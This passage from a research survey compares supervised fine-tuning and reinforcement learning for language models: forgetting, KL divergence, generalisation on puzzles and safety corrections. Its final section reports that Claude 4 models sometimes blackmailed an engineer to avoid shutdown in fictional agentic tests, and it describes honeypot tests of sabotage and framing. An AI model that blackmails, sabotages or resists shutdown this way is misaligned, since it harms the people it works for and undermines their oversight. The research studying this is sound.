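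Runs from both methods fell on a single curve relating forgetting to the KL divergence between the original and fine-tuned models. This divergence, KL(original ‖ new), is averaged over prompts from the new task, so computing it doesn't require the old tasks. A quadratic curve accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting (R² = 0.96). R² was 0.93 for the reverse divergence, KL(new ‖ original), but only 0.34 to 0.58 for three measures of how far the weights had moved and 0.52 to 0.55 for changes in the network's internal activations.

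In the language models, the R² for KL was 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the weaker fit to noise in the estimates. *TMS* (2026), which proposes a form of SFT on the model's own earlier outputs, also finds that methods that move the model further from the base model on new-task prompts tend to cause more forgetting.

This "law" is a correlation, and Shenfeld and colleagues say they have no mechanism for it. They do show that the drift extends to unrelated text. They compared the trained models' internal representations of random Wikipedia paragraphs with the original model's, on a scale where 1 means the same arrangement. At similar accuracy on the new task, RL models scored 0.94 and SFT models 0.56. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) examined the circuits formed by attention heads in a model of the same size, again trained on science questions. RL preserved more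 of these circuits than SFT did, but learned the new task more slowly.

### The nearest correct policy

According to the central lemma of *RL's Razor*, rejection sampling, which discards a model's incorrect answers, yields the distribution closest to the original model's among all distributions that produce only correct answers.

Suppose a model responds to the flawed business plan with flattery (A) 90 per cent of the time, one honest answer (B) 8 per cent, and another honest answer (C) 2 per cent.

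| | A (bad) | B (good) | C (good) | KL(new ‖ original) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Keep only the good samples | 0 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 2.30 |
| Imitate labels that always say B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2.53 |
| Imitate labels that always say C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3.91 |

Discarding A leaves B and C in their old ratio of four to one. To see why no other split is closer, write p for the original distribution and q for any distribution that gives only good answers. Then

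KL(q ‖ p) = −log p(good) + KL(q ‖ p restricted to good answers)

The first term is the same for every q, here −log 0.10, or 2.30. The second is zero only if q keeps the old ratio of B to C. Labels that are always C add 1.61, while labels that are always B add 0.22, so SFT need not move the model much further than the minimum if its training data happens to contain the answers the model already prefers. The first term also shows that any method must move the model a long way to correct an entrenched fault. If the model flattered 99 per cent of the time, even the nearest correct distribution would be 4.6 away.

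A policy-gradient step with rewards of 0 and 1 moves the model towards its own filtered answers. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that repeated filtering and fitting leads to the nearest correct policy, provided that each fit is almost exact and that the policies the model can represent form an exponential family. They acknowledge that neural networks generally don't meet the second condition. An ordinary gradient step doesn't meet the first either, and this affects the result. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) notes that, in a simplified model, policy gradient without a KL penalty collapses onto whichever valid strategies were most likely at the start. In the example it would end at "always B", because RL without the penalty raises the probability of the more likely of two good answers faster. That is not quite the nearest correct policy, but it is much nearer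 than "always C".

The theory and the forgetting law also use the divergence in opposite directions, with the new policy first in the theory's lemma and the original first in the law. With the original first, a policy that never gives answer A has an infinite divergence from the original. If training leaves A with a probability of 0.001, the divergence is 5.9 for a policy that keeps the four-to-one ratio and 6.4 for one that almost always gives C and leaves B at 0.001 too. Most of the divergence in both cases comes from reducing A's probability, which any successful correction has to do. The mismatch matters little in this example because, for any fixed probability of A, the four-to-one split gives the smallest divergence in both directions. For a real network, however, a proof about one direction does not carry over to the other.

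### Does on-policy data explain the difference?

The results of the four-way comparison on the chemistry questions, where forgetting depended on the source of the responses, also fit this account of KL. At the same accuracy, the on-policy methods (GRPO and 1–0 REINFORCE) stayed much closer to the original model than SFT and SimPO did.

Two further experiments in the paper suggest that forgetting depends on the distribution a model learns, whichever algorithm is used. In the digit task, Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the fully correct distribution nearest to the original model's for every image and drew SFT labels from it. SFT on these labels caused less forgetting than RL. They also used SFT to train a model on the outputs of an RL-trained model, and it matched RL's trade-off between learning and forgetting.

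Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) independently reached a similar conclusion in *Retaining by Doing*. They trained Llama and Qwen models of one to eight billion parameters on instruction following, general knowledge or an arithmetic puzzle, then measured how much performance fell on average across the other tasks, which included mathematics and two safety benchmarks. The responses used for SFT came from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The table gives the gain on the trained task and the average loss on the others, in percentage points. A negative loss is an improvement.

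| Trained task | Model | SFT: gain / loss | GRPO: gain / loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction following | Llama 8B | 25.2 / 27.8 | 18.4 / 3.4 |
| Instruction following | Qwen 7B | 24.2 / 5.6 | 17.0 / 0.2 |
| General knowledge | Llama 8B | 11.1 / 38.5 | 14.6 / −0.2 |
| General knowledge | Qwen 7B | 9.4 / 14.6 | 8.4 / 0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | Llama 8B | 25.5 / 36.4 | 60.4 / −0.5 |
| Arithmetic puzzle | Qwen 7B | 10.4 / 29.2 | 29.2 / −0.3 |

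The KL penalty was not responsible for most of this. GRPO did about as well without it, except in the Llama models trained on instruction following.

Chen and colleagues also tried SFT on correct answers sampled once from the starting model, which is the rejection sampling the lemma describes. According to the lemma, the model should have landed near the closest correct policy, but it forgot a great deal. A one-billion-parameter Llama trained this way on general knowledge lost 34.6 points on other tasks, compared with 0.3 under GRPO, and its measured KL divergence was about ten times as large. The likely reason is that the training data held at most five answers per question. Training for two epochs on the same few texts pulls the model towards their exact wording and away from the spread of answers they came from. When they drew fresh samples at the start of each epoch, SFT matched its usual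 accuracy on the new task with little or no forgetting. Sampling at every step, as RL does, therefore seems unnecessary for limiting forgetting.

The forgetting law held less well in their models. The correlation between KL divergence and forgetting was 0.52, so a linear fit would explain only about 27 per cent of the variation in forgetting. GRPO had the smallest divergences and the least forgetting, but among the SFT runs a larger divergence sometimes came with less forgetting. For example, the one-billion-parameter Llama diverged more when it imitated the larger model on general knowledge than when it imitated its own answers (48.4 against 39.3), but it forgot less (28.9 against 34.6).

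Chen and colleagues offer their own explanation, using a simulation. When the policy had two humps, one for old knowledge and one free to move, RL shifted the free hump to the new task and left the other nearly intact, while SFT took probability from both. If the new task lay far enough away, RL forgot as well. When the policy was a single bell curve, RL abandoned old knowledge faster than SFT. One might expect this, because SFT penalises a model for missing any part of the target, whereas RL lets it concentrate on one part.

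### A rival explanation

Lai, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning Naturally Mitigates Forgetting in Continual Post-Training*, attribute the difference to which questions update the model. They trained a seven-billion-parameter vision-language model on seven question-answering datasets in turn. By the end, accuracy on each dataset had fallen from its peak by an average of 10.4 points with SFT and 2.3 points with GRPO. On MMMU, a general test of college-level questions with images, the score started at 52.1, then fell to 40.1 with SFT but rose to 54.2 with GRPO.

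GRPO makes no update when all the sampled answers to a question score the same, so the model learns from questions at the edge of its ability and not from those far beyond it. SFT forces an update on every question, and Lai and colleagues think these updates overwrite old knowledge.

Their own follow-up experiment fits this explanation poorly. When they removed the questions that the model never answered correctly at the start, forgetting under GRPO rose from 2.3 to 4.5 points. Removing questions that produce no updates should not increase forgetting, although the model may have begun to answer some of these correctly later in training. Chen and colleagues tested the explanation with plain REINFORCE, which has no advantage estimate and so keeps updating on questions that the model always gets right. The model forgot nearly as little as it did under GRPO. This result counts against only half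 of the explanation, because REINFORCE with rewards of 0 and 1 also skips questions on which every sample fails.

The comparison has a simpler weakness. Lai and colleagues ran SFT at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ and RL at 10⁻⁶.

### Is it the learning rate?

Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, re-examined the worst case in the table above, where Llama 8B lost 38.5 points after SFT on general knowledge. With a lower learning rate and smaller batches, SFT matched GRPO's accuracy on the new task and the model forgot essentially nothing. On a tool-use task with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, gentler settings reduced the gain on the new task by 1.03 points but preserved 9.27 points of earlier performance. They argue that researchers usually choose SFT settings by the new task's score alone, although many settings with nearly the same score differ greatly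 in how much they make the model forget.

Their chemistry result conflicts directly with *RL's Razor*. On questions from the same collection, a well-tuned seven-billion-parameter Qwen gained 34.6 points and lost 1.4, whereas Shenfeld and colleagues found heavy losses at high accuracy in a Qwen model of that size. They also tried many settings, but no learning rate below 10⁻⁵, which may partly explain the difference.

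Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, separated the factors more cleanly by training small models on a teacher's token probabilities and varying only the source of the text, the direction of the KL divergence in the loss and the learning rate. Performance on unrelated benchmarks changed by at most 1.3 points at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, but fell by 11 to 14 points at 5 × 10⁻⁵. Whether the student or the teacher wrote the text made little difference, and in a finer sweep the teacher's text usually caused slightly less forgetting. This is good evidence that on-policy data is not what protects a model from forgetting in distillation. It is weaker evidence about ordinary SFT, because the teacher and student came from the same model family and the student was trained on the teacher's full distribution at each token, whereas ordinary SFT trains on a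 single token at each position.

However, a low learning rate does not always preserve a model's existing abilities. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) reports results for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on reasoning for one epoch. Its score for following instructions fell from 64.2 to 54.3 per cent at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, and to 40.5 per cent at the lower rate of 10⁻⁵. A second epoch at the lower rate raised the score by only about one point.

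On-policy training also kept some advantage after careful tuning. Joshi and colleagues compared SFT with self-distillation, in which the model trains on its own attempts, guided by a copy of itself that is given the reference answer. The two were about equal on chemistry and tool use, but self-distillation did better on American bar examination questions, where SFT could not improve much without forgetting. With forgetting limited to three points, self-distillation gained 18.5 points on these questions and SFT gained 7.3. Self-distillation also tolerated a wider range of learning rates. This matters because a developer can't test everything a model knows, and Joshi and colleagues found no training statistic, including how far the weights had moved, that predicted forgetting.

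Most of the losses they measured were on tests where the model has to write its answer, such as code, mathematics and refusals of harmful requests. Scores on multiple-choice tests held fairly steady. This suggests that the model may have kept some of the knowledge but become worse at expressing it.

### When RL forgets too

Cheng and colleagues trained two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Gemma-3-12B, on mathematics. SFT on answers from a larger Qwen model caused broad losses outside mathematics, and in Gemma it lowered every out-of-domain score. SFT used a learning rate fifty times that of RL, so settings may again explain part of these losses. RL did better, but it also lowered scores on some tasks, and the two models' scores often moved in opposite directions after the same RL training.

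In their explanation, a model answers a question by choosing a strategy and then carrying it out. RL strengthens every strategy that works on the training questions and keeps the model's old preferences among them, while SFT strengthens only the strategies in the training data. In both cases, the change carries over to other questions in proportion to how similar they look to the network. If one of those questions needs a strategy that was useless in training, the model gets worse at it. For example, a model rewarded for listing the weaknesses of business plans might also list the weaknesses of a poem written for a funeral.

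In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) present the strongest evidence that RL also causes forgetting. They suspected that earlier tests used tasks the models had partly met in pretraining, so they assembled five recent ones, including navigation, visual puzzles and financial charts. After a four-billion-parameter model had learned all five in turn, its average score on 11 general benchmarks had dropped from 59.5 to between 50.9 and 53.1 with three RL algorithms, and to 44.9 with SFT. RL therefore caused less forgetting than SFT but did not prevent it. In robotics, by contrast, *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports little forgetting when a model learns tasks in sequence with RL, and severe forgetting when SFT replaces RL. However, RL was only one of several parts of that method, and removing any of them brought the forgetting back.

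Luo and colleagues also explain why the forgetting law might fail. They prove that

loss of reward on an old task ≤ B × √(½ × H × KL on the old task)

where B is the range of the reward, H is the maximum length of a response in tokens, and the divergence is the average per token on prompts from the *old* task, with the old policy first. For responses of up to 100 tokens and rewards between 0 and 1, an average divergence of 0.0002 per token guarantees a loss of at most 10 points. Divergence on the new task gives no such guarantee. It can stand in for the right quantity only if the two tasks are similar. This would explain why a KL penalty on new-task prompts did not reliably reduce forgetting in their runs.

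Penalising changes to the weights that had moved most during earlier tasks did work. With this penalty, the four-billion-parameter model finished with an average accuracy of 67.3 per cent on the five tasks, compared with 55.9 for the best ordinary RL algorithm. Protecting an equal number of randomly chosen weights gave 56.2, so it evidently matters which weights move.

### Preserving faults along with abilities

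Staying close to the original model helps only where the original was good. A method that preserves whatever it does not train on should preserve faults as well as useful abilities. This is an inference, because none of these studies checked whether old faults survived training. Lai and colleagues also note that stable training can retain biases and unsafe capabilities.

The three-answer example shows how this could happen even on the trained prompt. Suppose that answer B gives an honest verdict on the business plan but supports it with an invented market statistic, and that the scorer checks only for flattery. Keeping the good samples multiplies the probability of every accepted answer by ten, so B rises from 8 to 80 per cent and the model now usually gives the invented statistic. Imitating C would have removed both the flattery and the invented statistic, but it would have changed the model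 more and perhaps caused more forgetting.

SFT disturbs more of a model's behaviour, but nobody chooses what it erases, so it is not a way to clear out unknown faults. Good behaviour from earlier training is as vulnerable as any other. Chen and colleagues included two safety benchmarks among their unrelated tests because fine-tuning often erodes a model's safety training.

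## Does reinforcement learning teach rules where supervised training teaches examples?

Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) made the best-known claim about how broadly the two methods generalise. In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, they argued that RL teaches a model rules it can apply elsewhere, while SFT teaches it to reproduce its training examples. A program can check the answers to their tasks, which makes the comparison cleaner than it would be for a fault like flattery.

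### New card values and new directions

One task is a card game in which the model sees four playing cards and has to combine their numbers, using each once, into a formula that equals 24. The prompt set the value of jacks, queens and kings at 10 in training and at 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where every hand had at least one of these cards. The other task is to follow written directions through the streets of New York. The model had to give each turn as a compass direction ("north", "southeast") in training and as a relative one ("left", "slightly right") in the test. Both tasks had a text version and a version with images.

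Chu and colleagues first trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model with SFT. They then continued training it with either RL (the PPO algorithm) or more SFT, using the same amount of computation for each. They also tested the image versions with cards of the other colour and with streets in other cities.

| What changed in the test | Shared start | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card values, text | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
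| Card values, images | 11.2% | 14.2% | 5.6% |
| Direction words, text | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |
| Direction words, images | 35.7% | 45.0% | 2.5% |
| Card colour, images | 23.6% | 41.2% | 13.7% |
| City, images | 16.7% | 77.8% | 11.1% |

The two rows on direction words give the share of single steps that were right. With images, neither method completed more than 1 per cent of whole routes under the new direction words, because every step in a route must be right. The test in other cities has only 18 routes, so its figures correspond to 3, 14 and 2 routes. On the rules used in training, SFT did about as well as RL except in the card game with images, where it did not get much beyond 30 per cent at any learning rate.

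The results of the rule tests reflect forgetting at least as much as rule learning, because much of the gap between RL and SFT comes from SFT destroying abilities the starting model already had. That model got 80.8 per cent of steps right with direction words that were new to it. RL raised this accuracy by 11 points, while SFT wiped it out. In the card game, RL gained only 3.5 points and still lost 85 per cent of the games under the new rule.

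RL also needed SFT first. When Chu and colleagues applied RL directly to the original Llama model, every run failed because the model wrote long, rambling responses and the checker could not extract an answer from them. Too much SFT was also a problem. When SFT had overfitted the model so much that it got under 1 per cent of steps right with the new direction words, RL did not restore the lost ability.

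The two methods also gave the model different kinds of practice. The SFT examples went straight from the prompt to a perfect answer, while RL let the model try a hand up to five times, with a message from the checker after each failure. RL gained only 0.48 points on the new card values with a single attempt, compared with 5.99 points with ten. Chu and colleagues also tried SFT on examples that included failed attempts and the checker's messages. Accuracy under the new rule still fell, and they concluded that the cause was SFT itself and not the data. But those examples varied only the attempts and kept the same fixed rule for the face cards.

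### A rule that left out the instructions

Training cannot teach a model to obey an instruction that never changes. If every prompt says that face cards count as 10, a model that reads the instruction and a model that always assumes 10 give the same answers and have the same loss. In *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) suspected that SFT had produced a model that always assumes 10. They repeated the card game with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. In Sokoban, they trained the models with the commands up, down, left and right, then tested them with numbers, letters or arbitrary symbols instead.

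They then built a "fake" test, in which the prompt introduced new commands but the game accepted only the old ones, so a model could succeed only by ignoring the prompt's change. After SFT on bare answers, the Qwen model solved 98 per cent of ordinary puzzles, none of the puzzles with new commands and 93 per cent of the fake ones. It also solved 64 per cent of puzzles on a 10 × 10 grid, although its training had used only 6 × 6 grids. Memorised examples could not explain that result, so the model had learned a general way to play, but only with the original command words.

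The remedy was to vary the prompts. In each Sokoban example, Lin and colleagues replaced the four commands with random words and listed their meanings in the prompt. For the card game, they used several sets of values for the face cards. They also tried chain-of-thought examples, which show written reasoning before the answer. The table gives the Qwen model's success rates in per cent.

| Training | Sokoban, as trained | Sokoban, numbers | Sokoban, symbols | Cards, as trained | Cards, faces = 5 | Cards, faces = 11, 12, 13 |
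|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, bare answers | 98 | 0 | 0 | 61 | 23 | 6 |
| SFT, varied prompts | 91 | 89 | 84 | 78 | 71 | 7 |
| SFT, written reasoning | 100 | 80 | 22 | 95 | 90 | 86 |
| SFT, both | 100 | 98 | 100 | 96 | 93 | 89 |
| RL after brief SFT | 90 | 69 | 55 | 93 | 80 | 80 |

Varied prompts almost completely fixed the failure on Sokoban, but not on the original paper's test. With face cards worth 11, 12 and 13, they raised success only from 6 to 7 per cent, while written reasoning raised it to 86 per cent. In that test the model has to read the new rule and calculate with numbers it never saw in training, and training on bare answers evidently doesn't teach it to do so.

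The comparison with RL is less fair than it looks in the table, because Lin and colleagues did not run RL with varied prompts. The closest match is between RL and SFT on written reasoning, both with fixed prompts, and the results are mixed. SFT did better in the card game and on Sokoban with numbers, but much worse on Sokoban with symbols. The RL run with Llama is very weak evidence, because it reached only 43 per cent on the version of Sokoban used in training. The written reasoning used for SFT also came from an eight-billion-parameter Qwen model that Lin and colleagues had first trained on each task with RL.

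They also tried penalising SFT for drifting from the original model. This helped with new instructions, but less than varying the prompts did.

### Length of training, written reasoning and model strength

*Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* examines a broader kind of transfer, from mathematics to other subjects. Its main experiment trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model that had only been pretrained, using 20,480 mathematics problems. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote solutions with long reasoning, and the researchers kept only those with correct answers.

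SFT first lowered the model's scores, then raised them above their starting levels. The score on graduate-level science questions fell from 41.8 to 28.3 per cent after 20 steps, then climbed to 63.3 per cent by the end of the eighth epoch. On programming problems it fell from 37.5 to 14.8 and then rose to 55.1. Instruction following was worse after one epoch but also finished above its starting level. Early in training, the model wrote very long responses that kept exploring unproductive paths, averaging about 22,000 tokens on programming problems at step 40. The responses became shorter as the scores recovered. Stopping a comparison after one epoch can therefore make unfinished training look like a failure to generalise.

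However, longer training helps only if the examples contain something useful that carries over to new problems. Lin and colleagues saw the opposite pattern with bare answers and fixed prompts, where accuracy on new instructions rose briefly and then collapsed. When *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* removed the reasoning but kept the same questions and final solutions, the programming score ended at 40.3 instead of 55.1. With human-written solutions of mixed quality, it dropped to 20.4.

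They also trained the model on Countdown, a number game much like the card game, with written reasoning. SFT on Countdown alone raised the programming score from 37.5 to 43.8 and the score on a standard mathematics test from 77.8 to 91.5. The procedures in the examples, such as checking a result or backtracking, seem to have transferred even though the subject matter was trivial. Weaker models benefited less. A 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the mathematics data got worse at programming and science and kept writing overlong responses, as if it had copied the style of the examples without learning how to reason.

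Training on solutions with written reasoning also made the 14-billion-parameter model give fully harmful answers more often. On a set of harmful requests, the rate rose from 20.0 to 53.7 per cent, compared with 23.3 per cent after training on the same solutions without the reasoning.

The same paper compares SFT with GRPO using the same starting model, questions and number of updates. SFT scored higher on all five reasoning tests, including 63.3 in science against 51.2 for the better of two GRPO runs, while results on instruction following and truthfulness were mixed. But SFT had worked solutions from a larger model, while GRPO had only the model's own attempts. The paper also did not equalise total computation, and it warns against reading the comparison as a general ranking.

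### Matching the number of responses

SFT datasets often have one response per question, while RL samples many. Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed this difference in *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 mathematics questions and tested it on 12 benchmarks outside mathematics, such as planning, science and Chinese-language exams. RL with eight sampled responses per question raised the model's average score from 33.8 to 43.8.

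The responses used for SFT came from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, from the model just trained with RL, or from both.

| SFT data | From the 14B model | From the RL-trained model | Best mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct response per question | 34.9 | 38.7 | 40.1 |
| As many responses as RL used | 36.7 | 43.7 | 44.4 |

SFT came close to RL when it was trained on as many *correct* responses as RL, about 39,600. To match the total number of responses, Hou and colleagues added about 98,600 with wrong final answers, which SFT also imitated in full. These did little harm, apparently because most of the steps leading to the wrong answers were sound. Replacing about 10,000 of them with correct responses left the average almost unchanged, at 43.4.

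SFT's lead of 0.6 points with the best mixture is too small to show that it beats RL. Each average has a standard error of about 0.4, and Hou and colleagues trained each model only once. On a second Qwen model, SFT with the best mixture scored 42.6 and RL scored 42.5. The evidence that the two methods tie is much stronger, at least when the responses come from an RL-trained model. With responses from the 14-billion-parameter model alone, SFT remained seven points behind.

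The averages may not measure only reasoning. In the experiment with one response per question, about 70 per cent of RL's lead over SFT on the larger model's responses came from two related benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and MMLU-Pro+. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, so guessing should score about 10 per cent. The SFT model scored 1.1 per cent and the RL model 45.7 per cent. A score that far below chance suggests that the SFT model often failed to give an answer the marking program could read.

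Hou and colleagues attribute the benefit of more responses per question to rare solution methods. They had another language model label the methods in each response, and found 101 methods in the data with one response per question and 132 in the data with eight. When they left the rarer methods out of the training data, the model used them less often on MMLU-Pro, and the number of correct responses that used them fell from 108 to 40. Repeating a smaller set of responses until the computation matched gave worse results, so extra computation does not explain the benefit.

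This seems to conflict with *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, where eight passes over 2,500 examples beat one pass over 20,000 with the same number of steps. But Hou and colleagues changed the number of responses per question, while *Rethinking Generalization* changed the number of questions. A single pass over 20,000 long solutions may also have left the model only partly recovered from its early dip.

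Hou and colleagues also prove a result for a one-layer network in which each question has K correct answers, each reached by a different method. After SFT, the network succeeds almost always on new questions whose method made up at least 1/log K of the training data. If the method's share was 1/K or less, the probability of a correct answer is at most one half. After RL, the network succeeds with every method. But it starts out equally likely to use each method, so RL has no initial differences to amplify. A real model starts out more likely to use some methods than others, and RL without a KL penalty tends to increase those differences, as Cheng and colleagues showed in a simplified model.

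### Is it the algorithm or the usual practice?

None of the comparisons held everything equal.

| Comparison | Starting model | Prompts | Computation | Source of SFT responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues | Same | Same fixed rule | Matched | Expert solutions |
| Lin and colleagues | Same, but RL had brief SFT first | Varied only for some SFT runs | Not matched | Search programs, or an RL-trained 8B model |
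| *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* | Same | Same | Same number of updates | A 32B model |
| Hou and colleagues | Same | Same | Matched for updates, not for producing the data | The RL-trained model, a 14B model or both |

Even matching computation skews the comparison. RL spends much of its computation writing responses, and by Chu and colleagues' own formula, each token that RL trains on in the card game takes about three times as much computation as a token of SFT. With equal computation, SFT therefore got about three times as much training on a narrow set of examples, the condition under which Lin and colleagues saw accuracy on new instructions collapse.

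"SFT memorizes" does not hold as a claim about the algorithm, because the runs that ignored new commands and the runs that followed them used the same SFT loss and differed only in their data. The claim describes a common practice fairly well, in which developers train on one fixed prompt, with bare answers or a single response per question from an outside source.

RL still has an advantage despite the replies. In the original experiments, RL and SFT used the same fixed rule, and the reward did not favour reading the rule any more than the SFT loss did, yet the RL model kept following new instructions. This is probably because RL strengthens responses the model already writes. If a model already reads the rule, RL preserves that behaviour, whereas SFT on expert answers can replace it with a shortcut. RL also produces varied responses and written reasoning during training, without anyone designing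 them. The SFT data that matched RL in Hou and colleagues' experiment, and the reasoning examples in Lin and colleagues', came from models already trained with RL. These experiments show that SFT can pass on behaviour that generalises, but not that it would have found such behaviour without RL.

Long tasks may be harder still for SFT. *MEM1* (2025) describes a model that answers several questions in one session. The RL version was trained on sessions with two questions, and the SFT version on good examples with one, two and three. The score counts exactly correct answers. With four questions, the RL model scored 1.12 and the SFT model 0.63. With six, they scored 1.63 and 0.09. A model trained only on good examples has little practice in continuing after its own mistakes, and a longer session gives it more chances to make them. Training on the model's own attempts could provide that practice,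 but the comparison does not test this explanation, and more varied SFT examples might have narrowed the gap.

### Varied prompts and several acceptable answers

These experiments concern puzzles and examinations, and conduct may generalise differently. But the problem of the fixed instruction also applies to correcting a fault. Suppose that every prompt in a dataset against flattery contains a flawed business plan and every response criticises it. "Judge the plan honestly" and "always criticise" then fit the examples equally well, just as reading the card rule and assuming 10 both fitted the card examples. The developer can separate the two by adding good plans, which an honest response would praise, but not by adding more flawed ones. The developer should also vary whatever else stays constant by accident, such as the opening instructions, the kind of work under review and the way the user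 asks. RL needs this variety as well, since two rules that lead to the same responses on every training prompt receive the same reward.

It also helps to include several acceptable responses to each prompt that reach an honest verdict in different ways. The developer can sample responses from the model itself and keep the honest ones. Hou and colleagues' use of wrong answers does not justify including flattering responses. A failed solution in mathematics may contain ten correct steps and one mistake, but a flattering response is an example of the fault that the training is meant to correct.

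## How far does a correction of conduct spread?

A program can check a model's play in a card game but not whether the model will be honest in a situation its developers never thought of. Researchers who study conduct therefore train a model in one set of situations and count its failures in another, usually with a second language model as the judge. Most of their experiments use a single training method and vary the data, and only a few compare SFT with RL.

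### SFT and RL on the same safety prompts

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) directly compared SFT and RL on reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It found these models much less safe than an ordinary chat model of the same size. The training prompts came from STAR-1, a safety dataset with responses written by DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. SFT trained the models to imitate those responses, while RL used only the prompts and a reward model.

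The table shows two safety tests and two reasoning tests. AttaQ consists of adversarial questions, and a different reward model scores the responses from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench measures the share of risky requests that a model refuses. SafeChain is another safety dataset for SFT.

| Model and training | AttaQ | AIR-Bench | Graduate science (%) | Competition mathematics, 2024 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
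| DeepSeek-distilled 7B, untreated | 0.37 | 0.26 | 49.2 | 46.3 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.37 | 0.25 | 48.5 | 42.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 47.5 | 46.9 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.78 | 0.66 | 49.7 | 49.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, untreated | 0.73 | 0.40 | 59.5 | 74.2 |
| SFT on SafeChain | 0.49 | 0.29 | 57.0 | 67.6 |
| SFT on STAR-1 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 59.8 | 74.7 |
| RL on STAR-1 prompts | 0.81 | 0.58 | 58.3 | 75.2 |

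RL beat SFT on both safety tests with both models, by between 0.02 and 0.07. The choice of SFT dataset made a much larger difference. Qwen3 8B scored 0.78 on AttaQ after SFT on STAR-1 but 0.49 after SFT on SafeChain, compared with 0.73 before this training. Jia and colleagues conclude that RL also preserves reasoning better, which holds for the 7B model, but Qwen3 8B did slightly worse on science after RL than after SFT on STAR-1.

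The benefit of SFT also depended on the model. SFT on STAR-1 raised the AttaQ score of the DeepSeek-distilled model by 0.39, but it raised the score of Granite, an IBM model with a different architecture, by only 0.02. Granite started with a higher score than the distilled model but finished with a lower one. Jia and colleagues suspect that the improvements differed because of where the responses came from. STAR-1 and the distilled model both derive from DeepSeek-R1, and the distilled model already assigned the STAR-1 text a higher probability than Granite did. RL needs no supplied responses, and on Granite it beat SFT in most categories of harm.

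To test whether each correction also affected mathematical reasoning, the researchers measured how uncertain the 7B model was about the next token around words such as "wait" and "but", where a chain of reasoning may change course. On unsafe prompts, SFT cut the average uncertainty from 0.24 to 0.12 and RL cut it to 0.09. On competition mathematics, SFT cut it from 3.12 to 2.73, while RL left it at 3.00. RL therefore had the larger effect on unsafe prompts, where the change was intended, and the smaller effect on mathematics, at least in this model.

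This comparison does not isolate the effect of the algorithm, because SFT used DeepSeek-R1's responses while RL used the judgements of an eight-billion-parameter reward model. Neither safety test penalises a model for refusing harmless requests. Both tests also measure much the same behaviour that the training targeted, refusing harmful requests in a chat, so they show little about how the model behaves in situations less like the training.

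### Examples that give reasons

Anthropic had to extend a correction from chat to agentic settings, in which the model acts through tools, for example by sending emails. In fictional agentic tests, its Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent their own shutdown. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, attribute the failure mostly to a gap in the safety training, nearly all of which had consisted of chat without tools. They think that outside this setting the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining, including science fiction about badly behaved AI.

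Researchers used SFT to train Claude Sonnet 4 on several datasets, then measured how often it misbehaved in three kinds of "honeypot". These scenarios gave the model a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

| SFT data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Scenarios like the test, ordinary good responses | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the test, responses that give ethical reasons | 30 million | 3% |
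| More of the same | 85 million | 1% |
| Conversations giving ethical advice | 3 million | about 1% |

The 15 per cent is surprisingly high, because all of the roughly 10,000 examples showed an assistant resisting a temptation very like the ones in the test. But the examples were ordinary responses from Claude, from which a language model had filtered out the bad ones, and this may explain why training on them had so little effect. When SFT trains a model on an unfiltered sample of its own responses, the updates to its weights cancel out on average, so anything it learns from a filtered sample comes from what the filter removed. If Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in the training scenarios about as often as in the test, the filter removed only about a fifth of the responses.

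To get better responses from Claude, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions to the prompt, then deleted them before training on the responses. The most effective instructions were to be open about uncertainty, oppose deception and defer to humans on final decisions. Claude made the same decision as before, but now also discussed its ethical obligations. It did this in the visible response because the researchers had turned off its private reasoning.

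The advice conversations were much less like the test, because the *user* faced the dilemma, such as whether to reach a reasonable goal by evading oversight, and the assistant only gave advice. This dataset matched the result of the largest honeypot dataset with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. Claude had rewritten every response while referring to the relevant part of Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character the company wants Claude to have. Without this rewriting, the misalignment rate was 19 per cent, barely better than with no training, so the topic alone did not produce the gain.

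Kutasov and colleagues conclude that models learn more from reasons than from actions. The honeypot results support this fairly well, because both sets of responses contained the same choice and the gap remained when the researchers cut the datasets to equal numbers of transcripts. The advice data is weaker evidence, since rewriting a response can improve its tone, detail and judgement as well as its reasons.

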